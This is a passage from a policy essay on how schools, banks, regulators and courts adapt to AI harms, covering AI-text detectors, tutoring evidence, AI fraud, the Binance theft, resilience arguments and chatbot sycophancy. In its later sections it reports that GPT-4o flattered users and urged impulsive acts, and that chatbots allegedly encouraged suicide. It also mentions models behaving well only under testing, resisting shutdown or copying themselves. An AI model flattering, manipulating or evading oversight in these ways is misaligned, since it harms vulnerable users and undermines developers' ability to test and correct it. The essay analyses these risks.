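Early research suggested that the errors fell mostly on students writing in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of them as AI-generated, compared with about 5 per cent of essays by American eighth-graders. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words, which lowers perplexity. When the researchers asked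 ChatGPT to make the vocabulary sound more native, the false-positive rate fell to about 12 per cent, so students who had written their own essays could reduce the risk of a false accusation by having AI revise them.

That study was small, and detectors have changed since. Turnitin reported that its detector had a significant bias against non-native writers only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Hao cites larger studies from 2024 in which carefully developed detectors showed no such bias, although Hao co-wrote them and works for ETS, which runs the TOEFL and has an interest in detection. The problem persists in cheaper tools. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. Individual detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of the manuscripts.

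The best commercial detectors now do much better. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages that established writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 per cent. All three caught nearly every AI passage written from a simple prompt, but missed 10 to 18 per cent when the AI imitated a particular author's style. In an earlier test, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5 per cent and still catch AI text reliably.

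These tests used novels, news, reviews and similar texts, few of them written by students. In a learning experiment at Middlebury College, the college barred half of the student participants from using AI and watched them as they wrote, but Pangram still classified 6.6 per cent of their text as AI-generated. Some of those students may have broken the rule, but false positives probably account for part of the figure.

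Detectors also go out of date. Hao trained detectors on essays from several OpenAI models, and those trained on the GPT-4 generation did poorly at recognising essays by GPT-5. A detector trained on all the models together did well on each of them, but someone has to retrain it whenever a new model appears. A school that hasn't checked its detector since buying it in 2024 may be relying on one that no longer works well.

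### Supervised writing, official guidance and training

Changing the assignment is a more durable answer. A student who writes by hand in a supervised room can't use a chatbot, however capable it is. Hao recommends combining take-home essays with supervised writing, so that teachers can compare the two, and using records of keystrokes and revisions where they exist. Under its revised rules, the University of Sydney closely supervises some assessments and generally allows AI in the others, on the grounds that it cannot enforce a ban there. But supervised exams are poor at assessing some kinds of work, such as long research projects, and they take up staff time.

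Official guidance came more slowly. UNESCO published guidance on generative AI in education in September 2023, and at least 37 American states now have their own, according to the Associated Press's *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026). Much of it promotes AI literacy, which roughly means knowing how AI works, when to trust it and how to use it responsibly. There is no agreed definition of AI literacy or method of teaching it.

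State guidance doesn't necessarily reach classrooms. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline figure from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The Index also found that four in five American students use AI for schoolwork, while half of schools have no AI policy.

Estimates of how many students use AI vary, partly because surveys cover different ages and uses, but all of them show that use is common. According to MeriTalk, the RAND survey *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) found that the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48 per cent in May 2025 to 62 per cent that December. In a 2026 survey of 1,017 American teenagers, described by Zimmermann in *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens*, seven in ten used AI for schoolwork, and 63 per cent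 of those users had asked it for an answer.

Teachers use AI too, often without training. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, found that 85 per cent of American teachers used it in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information from their school (GovTech, *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up*, 2026). By November 2026, four in ten teachers still said they had received no training (Rubin, *Survey: Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School*).

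AI companies have paid for some of the training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy was meant to reach 400,000 teachers over five years. Many school districts do not have money for such training. But the companies want to sell to schools, so they have little reason to fund a course on when schools should not use their products.

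### Whether AI helps students learn

Most students had started using chatbots well before there was good evidence on how they affect learning. In March 2026, Stanford University's *Understanding the Evidence Base on AI in K-12 Education* covered more than 800 papers and found only 20 high-quality studies that could show whether an AI tool had changed outcomes.

One of the most influential trials involved about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did about 48 per cent better while they had it, as Tremolada reports in *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar*. In a later exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, also tested a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions, which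 almost eliminated the harm. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* found the same pattern in several studies. General chatbots improved the work students handed in, but the advantage often disappeared in exams, while tools made for teaching tended to produce lasting gains.

The Middlebury experiment gives a more favourable picture of ordinary chatbots. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. All then took a test without it, and another a week later. The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second.

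The benefit seems to have depended on what students asked for. Most used the chatbot to explain things, and their advantage largely lasted. Those who had it write the essay got much better marks for that essay, but had no advantage a week later. Contractor and Reyes suggest that once the AI is writing the essay, a student's own effort no longer improves it, so the student makes less effort and learns less. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because only a handful of students had the chatbot write the essay, and they had chosen to work that way. Experiments that steered learners towards using the same tool as a tutor are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes identified six, and later test scores rose in four of them.

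AI tutors did well in two more recent trials. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) assigned 2,383 students from many subjects to an hour with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or unrelated videos. The researchers tested them before and after with new questions modelled on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Students with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and almost exactly as much as those with human tutors. However, they took the second test straight after the hour, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered later. In England, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI platform with ordinary revision for school science exams. Students who were offered the platform did better by 0.33 standard deviations, according to Stanford University's summary.

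So AI can help students learn when it makes them think, and can harm them when it does the thinking for them. A school following this evidence would focus more on which AI tools students use, and how, than on whether they use AI at all. Few schools seem to have had the information or staff to do that. In September, *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy to guide them* (Gaines, 2026) reported that districts were still adopting AI tools based on very limited research.

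The largest districts have gone back to bans. In September 2026, New York announced a one-year pause on generative AI tools for students up to eighth grade, affecting nearly 600,000 children. Los Angeles is blocking such tools on student devices in every grade while it writes a policy. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) credits organised parents with forcing New York to change course after it issued guidance in March.

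New York's second ban is better designed than its first. The city is letting up to 50,000 high-school students use AI in five limited pilots, and a coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will assess the results and publish recommendations, according to the city's announcement, which Hetzscholdt (2026) reposted in *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*. High-school students will also get AI literacy classes twice a year.

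However, Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that officials admitted having little hard data on how much AI New York City's 1,600 schools were using. Without knowing how much students used it beforehand, the coalition will struggle to say what the pause changed. Officials announced the ban eight days before term and had not yet given schools written instructions. Enforcement may also be difficult because companies now build AI into ordinary software. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reported that switching it off across a whole district may be impossible.

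The evidence on learning does not clearly support or condemn the pause. The trials described above tested teenagers and adults, so they provide little evidence about young children, and caution with that age group is reasonable. But the pause also covers purpose-built tutors, which have done better in trials than general chatbots. It looks more like a response to worried parents than to research, although the pilots may eventually produce some relevant evidence.

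### What could carry over from schools

Nearly four years of practice have left schools with some habits that could be useful elsewhere. New York has banned ChatGPT, lifted the ban, issued guidance and imposed a pause, which shows at least a willingness to change policy. But schools can revise a rule without learning from it, and only the latest change came with a plan to find out whether it worked. If such plans become normal, officials in other fields could copy the practice of setting an end date, trying the alternative on a small scale and publishing the results.

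Education has also brought governments and AI companies into regular contact. In 2025, for example, Estonia agreed to work with OpenAI on giving secondary-school students access to ChatGPT. An education ministry with such an agreement knows people at the company and has some bargaining power as a customer. However, those people probably work on sales and education rather than on testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and the ministry would not know what to ask the staff who do that testing. In an emergency, the ministry's contacts would be useful mainly if someone had already arranged for them to connect it with the right people.

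Schools' research on learning may be more useful in preparing for catastrophic risks than any of their rules on chatbots. Bernardi and colleagues describe a slow path to loss of control in which people hand decisions to AI because it is quicker or better, until nobody can check its work. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay is doing something similar on a tiny scale. Schools are producing controlled evidence on when people keep a skill while using AI and when they lose it. An army or a hospital that wants its staff to be able to overrule a machine could use that evidence, but it would still need its own trials, since an expert with twenty years of practice may not lose skills in the way a beginner fails to gain them.

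Beyond that, schools can do little against a catastrophe. They have no role in containing a model that resists shutdown and no way to notice that someone is making a pathogen. Their staff are not trained to judge either danger. Schools have also been able to learn by trial and error because they survive their mistakes. A false accusation can do a student serious harm, but the school can withdraw it and change its rules the next term.

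Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that the benefit is indirect. Millions of students, parents and teachers now know from experience that AI can be useful, persuasive and wrong, and they may support better policy than they would if they knew AI only from films.

Some evidence supports the first half of this reply. At the end of their experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their test scores. Students who had not been allowed to use AI expected it to add 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect of 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. A single session with AI apparently brought expectations close to the real effect, at least among people who had just taken the tests.

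However, people do not always learn from experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 per cent faster. The tools made them 19 per cent slower, but afterwards they still believed they had worked about 20 per cent faster. Unlike the students, they had not sat a test that might have shown them what they could do without AI.

Students' use of AI for homework rose sharply in 2025, and so did their concern about it. Education Week (2026) reported that the share of American middle-school students concerned that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48 per cent in February 2025 to 68 per cent in December. In a September 2026 poll by the National Parents Union, an advocacy group, 77 per cent of parents wanted schools to teach students to use AI effectively and 85 per cent supported teaching them about AI safety.

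The second half of the reply, that familiarity leads to support for better policy, has much less evidence behind it. These surveys asked about homework, critical thinking and lessons. Someone can understand that a chatbot invents quotations and still have no view on whether a government should be able to stop a dangerous training run. New York could test the connection cheaply by asking high-school students about such powers before and after their AI literacy classes, and comparing their answers with those of students who have not yet taken the classes.

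## Defences against AI fraud and the case for general resilience

Banks and police forces face professional criminals who study each new defence and look for a way round it, while schools mostly deal with their own students. Fraud is therefore a harder test of whether institutions can adapt to AI. The results are also easier to measure, because victims can usually say how much money they lost.

### How AI fraud works and what it costs

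A voice-cloning program can imitate someone from a short recording, such as a clip on social media. A criminal can then use the cloned voice to phone that person's grandmother, sounding frightened, and ask for money to get out of trouble. Deepfake video can imitate faces in the same way. These tricks are old, but AI makes them more convincing and much cheaper to repeat.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes several kinds of AI fraud. Criminals imitate a company's chief executive to order a payment. They make videos in which celebrities seem to recommend an investment, and use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations with potential victims. Some disguise their voices in online job interviews, generally to get access to the employer's computer network.

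In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That was about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion people reported losing to all internet crime. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI total, while calls from fake relatives in distress cost a little over $5 million.

The cost of AI fraud is probably much higher than reported losses. The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise AI may have been involved, and the better a voice clone is, the less likely the victim is to mention it. However, a complaint that mentions AI does not show that the fraud would have failed without it.

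### How well the defences work

The simplest defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and call the person back on a number you already have. Confirming through a second channel works however good the imitation is, and supervised exams have the same advantage against chatbots. Looking for flaws is less dependable because better software will remove the signs the FBI mentions, such as interviewees whose lips do not match their words. But frightened people forget to call back, so scammers press their victims to hurry. The FBI's advice, quoted in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, is to "Take a Beat" first.

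Provenance labels are meant to show where a picture or recording came from. Some cameras and AI tools attach a signed record to each file, and some developers add a hidden watermark. A newspaper can use these to check a photograph. But a fraudster can choose a tool that adds no label, and ordinary phone calls don't carry one. As long as most genuine recordings are also unlabelled, a missing label is very little evidence that a recording is fake.

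Takedown duties apply after a fake has appeared. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives American platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or deepfake, once the person shown reports that they did not consent to it. The EU has banned apps that make such deepfakes. Quick removal can stop an image from spreading further, but it doesn't help with scam calls, which are over before anyone can report them.

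Banks also check the identity of new customers, partly to stop criminals from opening accounts to receive stolen money. Deepfakes make these checks harder when they are done by camera, and criminals can avoid them by paying a real person for the use of an account.

The best evidence on any of these defences comes from Britain and concerns reimbursement. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms there have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. This gives receiving banks a financial reason to look for criminals among their own customers, which they mostly lacked before.

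Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and administration, so the benefits exceeded the costs. The evaluation covers scams of every kind, with or without AI.

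It is less certain how much of the fall was due to the rule. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms that had previously had the most of it, as one would expect if the rule was working, and the evaluation concludes that the rule was at least part of the cause. Some criminals may have moved to payments the rule does not cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. That gap could matter a lot for AI fraud, because about three quarters of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures involved cryptocurrency.

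There are also signs that the improvement may not last. According to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR publishes Q1 2026 APP scams reimbursement dashboard*, refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the policy began. Firms count claims when they close them, so some of that money relates to older scams.

Critics of the rule had predicted that people would become careless if they expected a refund. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of reckless behaviour. But in a survey that Frontier Economics cites, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy, and the rest could not have become careless because of it.

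The FBI's Operation Level Up tries to reach people caught up in fake cryptocurrency investments before they lose everything. HSToday reports that it has notified more than 8,000 people and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or roughly $60,000 per person. The savings are based on an estimate of what victims would otherwise have lost. The operation is one of the few defences here that can act while the fraud is under way, without waiting for the victim to notice.

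### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company, met its supposed chief executive by video and then downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI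 tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems, and nine days later they began moving money.

The hackers first stole 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Binance received an alert and began suspending withdrawals, but that alone could not stop every transfer. Binance also had to invent procedures for revoking the hackers' permissions during the attack, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

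Binance had a lot of experience fighting fraud. In May it said its AI security features had saved users $10.5 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026). Those features protected customers from scams and phishing, but the hackers targeted Binance's own engineers. Security experts had warned about the fake job interview trick for years. Binance had also stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, so the June incident may have looked like another routine success.

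The AI tool made a familiar kind of attack worse. A company that gives an AI system access to its internal computers also gives that access to anyone who can take over the system. Calling back on a known number does not protect against this, because the system may be acting on instructions from a genuine account.

### The argument that defences add up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start with phishing emails, which trick employees into revealing passwords. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a thief, and the model has no information that distinguishes them. Searching social media for someone's employer is also innocent on its own. The harm comes from how the criminal combines these steps, which may happen outside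 the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will always be a weak defence, and that the main protection has to come at the point where an attacker tries to use the model's output. For phishing, that means email filters, secure browsers and trained staff.

They extend this to catastrophic risks. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to buy materials, so controls on those purchases should work whether the instructions came from a model or a library. Similarly, an AI system that tried to damage a power grid against its developer's wishes would meet the same security as a human hacker, so making the grid harder to attack would help against both.

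The alternative to resilience is what "AI as Normal Technology" calls nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. The paper argues that this would be nearly impossible to enforce as costs fall, and that it would leave society dependent on a few barriers. If someone stole a restricted model and there were no other defences, little would stop them. Many of the measures the paper favours, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would be useful whatever happens to AI. The paper acknowledges that others, such as encouraging the open release of models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

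The argument is strong where an attacker has to pass through a checkpoint that defenders can strengthen. It is less convincing about scale, because controls that can cope with a handful of skilled terrorists may not cope with thousands of people who have expert help. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI tends to favour the defender in cybersecurity, since companies can find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers exploit them. But according to The Block, Binance's research arm has estimated that in cryptocurrency, AI is currently twice as good at exploitation as at detection.

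The case for resilience also depends heavily on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread through the economy over decades, and they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning nobody knows whether it is above zero. They argue that organisations would give a system important decisions only after it had proved reliable in smaller ones. That is reassuring if a system behaves the same way when the stakes rise. They accept that a model might behave well only while people are testing it, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can solve. Someone who doubts that has much less reason to rely on downstream defences, because a more capable system might find ways around them that no human attacker has tried.

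OpenAI compares resilience with the growth of cybersecurity. Engineers developed encryption and common standards for the internet, and companies and governments set up monitoring systems and emergency response teams. No single law or company made the internet safe, but together these measures reduced the risk "to a level society could live with".

The comparison is fair for fraud. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but people still shop and bank online. Cybersecurity became so good partly because its practitioners have had millions of attacks to study. Like OpenAI's comparison with cars, this one fails for engineered pandemics, because a society can't live with a steady rate of them as it does with theft.

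In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. For biology, the Foundation favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and machines that clean indoor air. These general defences are useful because nobody has to predict which virus an attacker will choose.

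Fraud is not one of these four areas. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to invest deliberately in defences against identified dangers. The main advocates of resilience therefore give good reasons to build such defences, but they do not show that getting better at handling scams leads societies to build them.

### Which defences have wider uses

Of the defences against present-day harms, security repairs are the most useful against catastrophic risks, because fixing a software flaw closes that route to a thief, a hostile government or an AI system acting on its own. For the same reason, some developers have given defenders early access to models that are good at hacking. But fighting fraud gives institutions only limited practice at fixing software. Fraud made up 85 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and much of it works by persuading people to hand over money,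 without exploiting software flaws.

Incident response is nearly as general. The people who freeze stolen funds have to recognise an attack, decide who is in charge and cut off access, all within minutes. An AI company whose agent was misusing its permissions would need to do much the same. But the preparation has to be specific. In the Binance case, the company had an alert and people to respond to it, but no ready way to revoke the permissions that mattered. And cutting off access works only on systems the defender still controls, which may not include a copy that an AI system has made of itself elsewhere.

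Companies that make DNA to order could also use banks' methods of verifying documents and keeping records to check who their customers are. Cloud-computing companies could do the same before renting out enough computing power to train a dangerous model. But a would-be terrorist with a real passport and no criminal record would pass these checks, which mainly confirm that customers are who they claim to be. A DNA company also has to judge what a customer could do with the order.

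Confirming an order through a second channel has one promising use, which is to stop an AI agent from taking a drastic step based on a single message. An operator could require a person to approve the step on a separate system. This safeguard fails if the attacker controls both systems. At Binance, the hackers used one wallet developer's computer and credentials they had stolen from the other developer.

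Media literacy adds little to general resilience. People who have learned to distrust a strange phone call may be harder to fool with false rumours in an emergency, but their scepticism does not help to detect a pathogen or restrain a misbehaving model. Labelling and removing fake content could also help officials to correct false announcements during a disaster, but would do little about the disaster itself.

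Reimbursement is the least transferable defence, because money cannot bring back people who have died in an epidemic. It works against fraud because fraud consists of many fairly small losses, which banks can pay for and spread across all their customers. Even the Binance theft was a loss that money could repair. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that within a week the company said it had replenished 98 per cent of the affected assets.

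Banks tightened their controls when the British rule made them responsible for losses that had previously fallen on customers. AI developers currently bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, and making them liable for more of it might likewise lead them to take more care. Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible damage grows, since a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. For the worst cases, governments would have to require the precautions directly.

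### Whether anyone can measure resilience

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, sorts resilience measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login helps a hospital resist a cyberattack. Separating its networks lets it absorb an intrusion without shutting down, and offline backups help it recover. Reporting the attack to a body that can warn others helps everyone adapt.

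The review describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI risks, and many of the review's examples come from older dangers unrelated to AI. Funding is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone.

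*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how prepared a country is, divided into three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a weak health system. Coping capacity is what a country can use immediately after a shock, including emergency teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as security standards, training and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. For each part, an assessor picks indicators that can be counted or that experts can judge, such as how quickly organisations install security updates.

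A developer could use the results before releasing a model. If a country had weak cyber defences, the developer might make the model refuse more hacking-related requests there. A government could use the results to decide where to spend money.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data. They identified some plausible gaps, including medical stockpiles and a shortage of cybersecurity staff, but did not give the country an overall score. Much of the data was out of date. They had no agreed standard of adequate resilience, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. For biological risks, they relied partly on the Global Health Security Index. Researchers still dispute how well that index predicts deaths from COVID-19.

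The choice of indicators could also hide the difference between specific and general capacity. The framework's suggested measures of long-term cyber preparedness include both AI literacy and the protection of critical infrastructure. If these were combined into one score, a country that taught everyone to spot deepfakes could look better prepared for an attack on its power grid without having made the grid more secure. Publishing each indicator separately would avoid this.

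So far the framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but left it out because nobody had yet defined it in a way that let assessors measure a country's capacity to deal with it. They point to early research on measuring human oversight and on emergency plans for loss of control, which might eventually provide the missing indicators.

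## Courts and regulators on companion chatbots and sycophancy

When a chatbot encourages a delusion or a suicide, it does something its developer did not intend and often did not predict. In most AI fraud, by contrast, the model does what a criminal wants. Courts and regulators handling chatbot cases therefore have to deal with the behaviour of the model itself. They would face the same difficulty, in a far more dangerous form, if people lost control of an AI system, so experience with chatbots is more likely to carry over to that situation than experience with fraud.

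Many of the cases involve sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when that misleads or harms them. It is particularly dangerous in companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, but many people also confide in general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Part of the score reflects which answers people prefer.

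Suppose someone tells a chatbot they plan to quit their job and put their savings into a doubtful business. The chatbot could explain what is wrong with the plan or call it brave. If people approve of the second answer more often, training will favour it, even though nobody told the model to flatter anyone. The developer wanted helpful answers but rewarded approval, which is easier to measure.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update that combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own. One change added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

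OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval should not have been very reassuring, since people tend to like flattery. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but no test before release measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

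OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because it ran every copy of the model on computers it controlled. Its change to the release process may matter more in the long run. Before the GPT-4o episode, the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception, but mainly to track progress. Afterward, it said that deception and other behavioural problems could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. A deceptive model would be much harder to keep under control, so this is one of the clearest examples of a mistake about a present-day harm, flattery, leading a company to adopt a stricter rule about a more serious danger.

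Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now stops releases on safety grounds. In September 2026, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly in safety tests, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have done so without what it learned in 2025.

### How many users are in distress

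In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often conversations showed signs of serious distress.

| Possible signs | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

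In the suicide row, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the percentages cannot be added.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, which implies that roughly 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause this distress, since any group of 800 million people will include many who are suicidal or psychotic, and OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people who did not use a chatbot. The estimates are also uncertain because these conversations are rare, and even an accurate test for something rare will flag many cases wrongly, as with AI detectors in schools.

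### Whether developers understand what they fix

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that sycophancy shows how little developers understand their models. They contrast AI companies' response with NASA's after the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed the spacecraft's three crew members during a rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, including a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and they fixed the design. When an AI model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, companies retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases of psychosis and suicide.

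OpenAI investigated the GPT-4o update, and the software developer Simon Willison compared its account to a good post-mortem of a computer outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI explained which changes in training had probably made the model more sycophantic, but not how the model produced the behaviour, which Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can explain. The explanation was still useful, because a developer that knows a training signal encourages flattery can give that signal less weight.

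A second reply is that retraining has made bad responses less common. In October 2025 OpenAI compared its latest update with a version of GPT-5 released only two months earlier. It estimated that the update had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, by 65 per cent in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent in those involving emotional reliance. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

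OpenAI also reported that the share of acceptable responses on an automated test of difficult mental health conversations rose from 27 to 92 per cent, but this exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly. The estimates from ordinary use do not have this problem, but they still rely on OpenAI's own definition of a good response, and they do not measure what happened to the users.

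Outside evidence is less favourable. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in October 2026 that some protections in OpenAI's new ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that the rates have fallen, since they expect retraining to confine bad behaviour to unusual cases. The reduction matters for chatbots, because fewer people are likely to be hurt if a model gives 65 per cent fewer harmful answers. It is much less reassuring for loss of control, where a single failure could be catastrophic. A developer that has not found the cause of the behaviour also cannot be sure it will stay rare when a more capable model faces situations the tests did not cover.

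### Lawsuits over chatbot deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, and Google, which had close ties to the company. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product and that the companies were strictly liable, meaning she would have to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the companies were careless.

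Character Technologies replied that its chatbot was software, not a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge rejected the company's motion to dismiss the case. The judge let the product claim proceed where it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She was also "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech, which the American constitution would protect. On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE criticises her analysis of that issue as cursory.

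The ruling was an early decision by a trial court, which other judges do not have to follow. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases on undisclosed terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and the public did not get the full account of its design that a trial might have produced.

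In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nobody had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help. If the parents are right about the monitoring, OpenAI could detect the danger in time but had no effective way to act on it. A company could similarly fail to act on warnings about a user who was trying to make a weapon.

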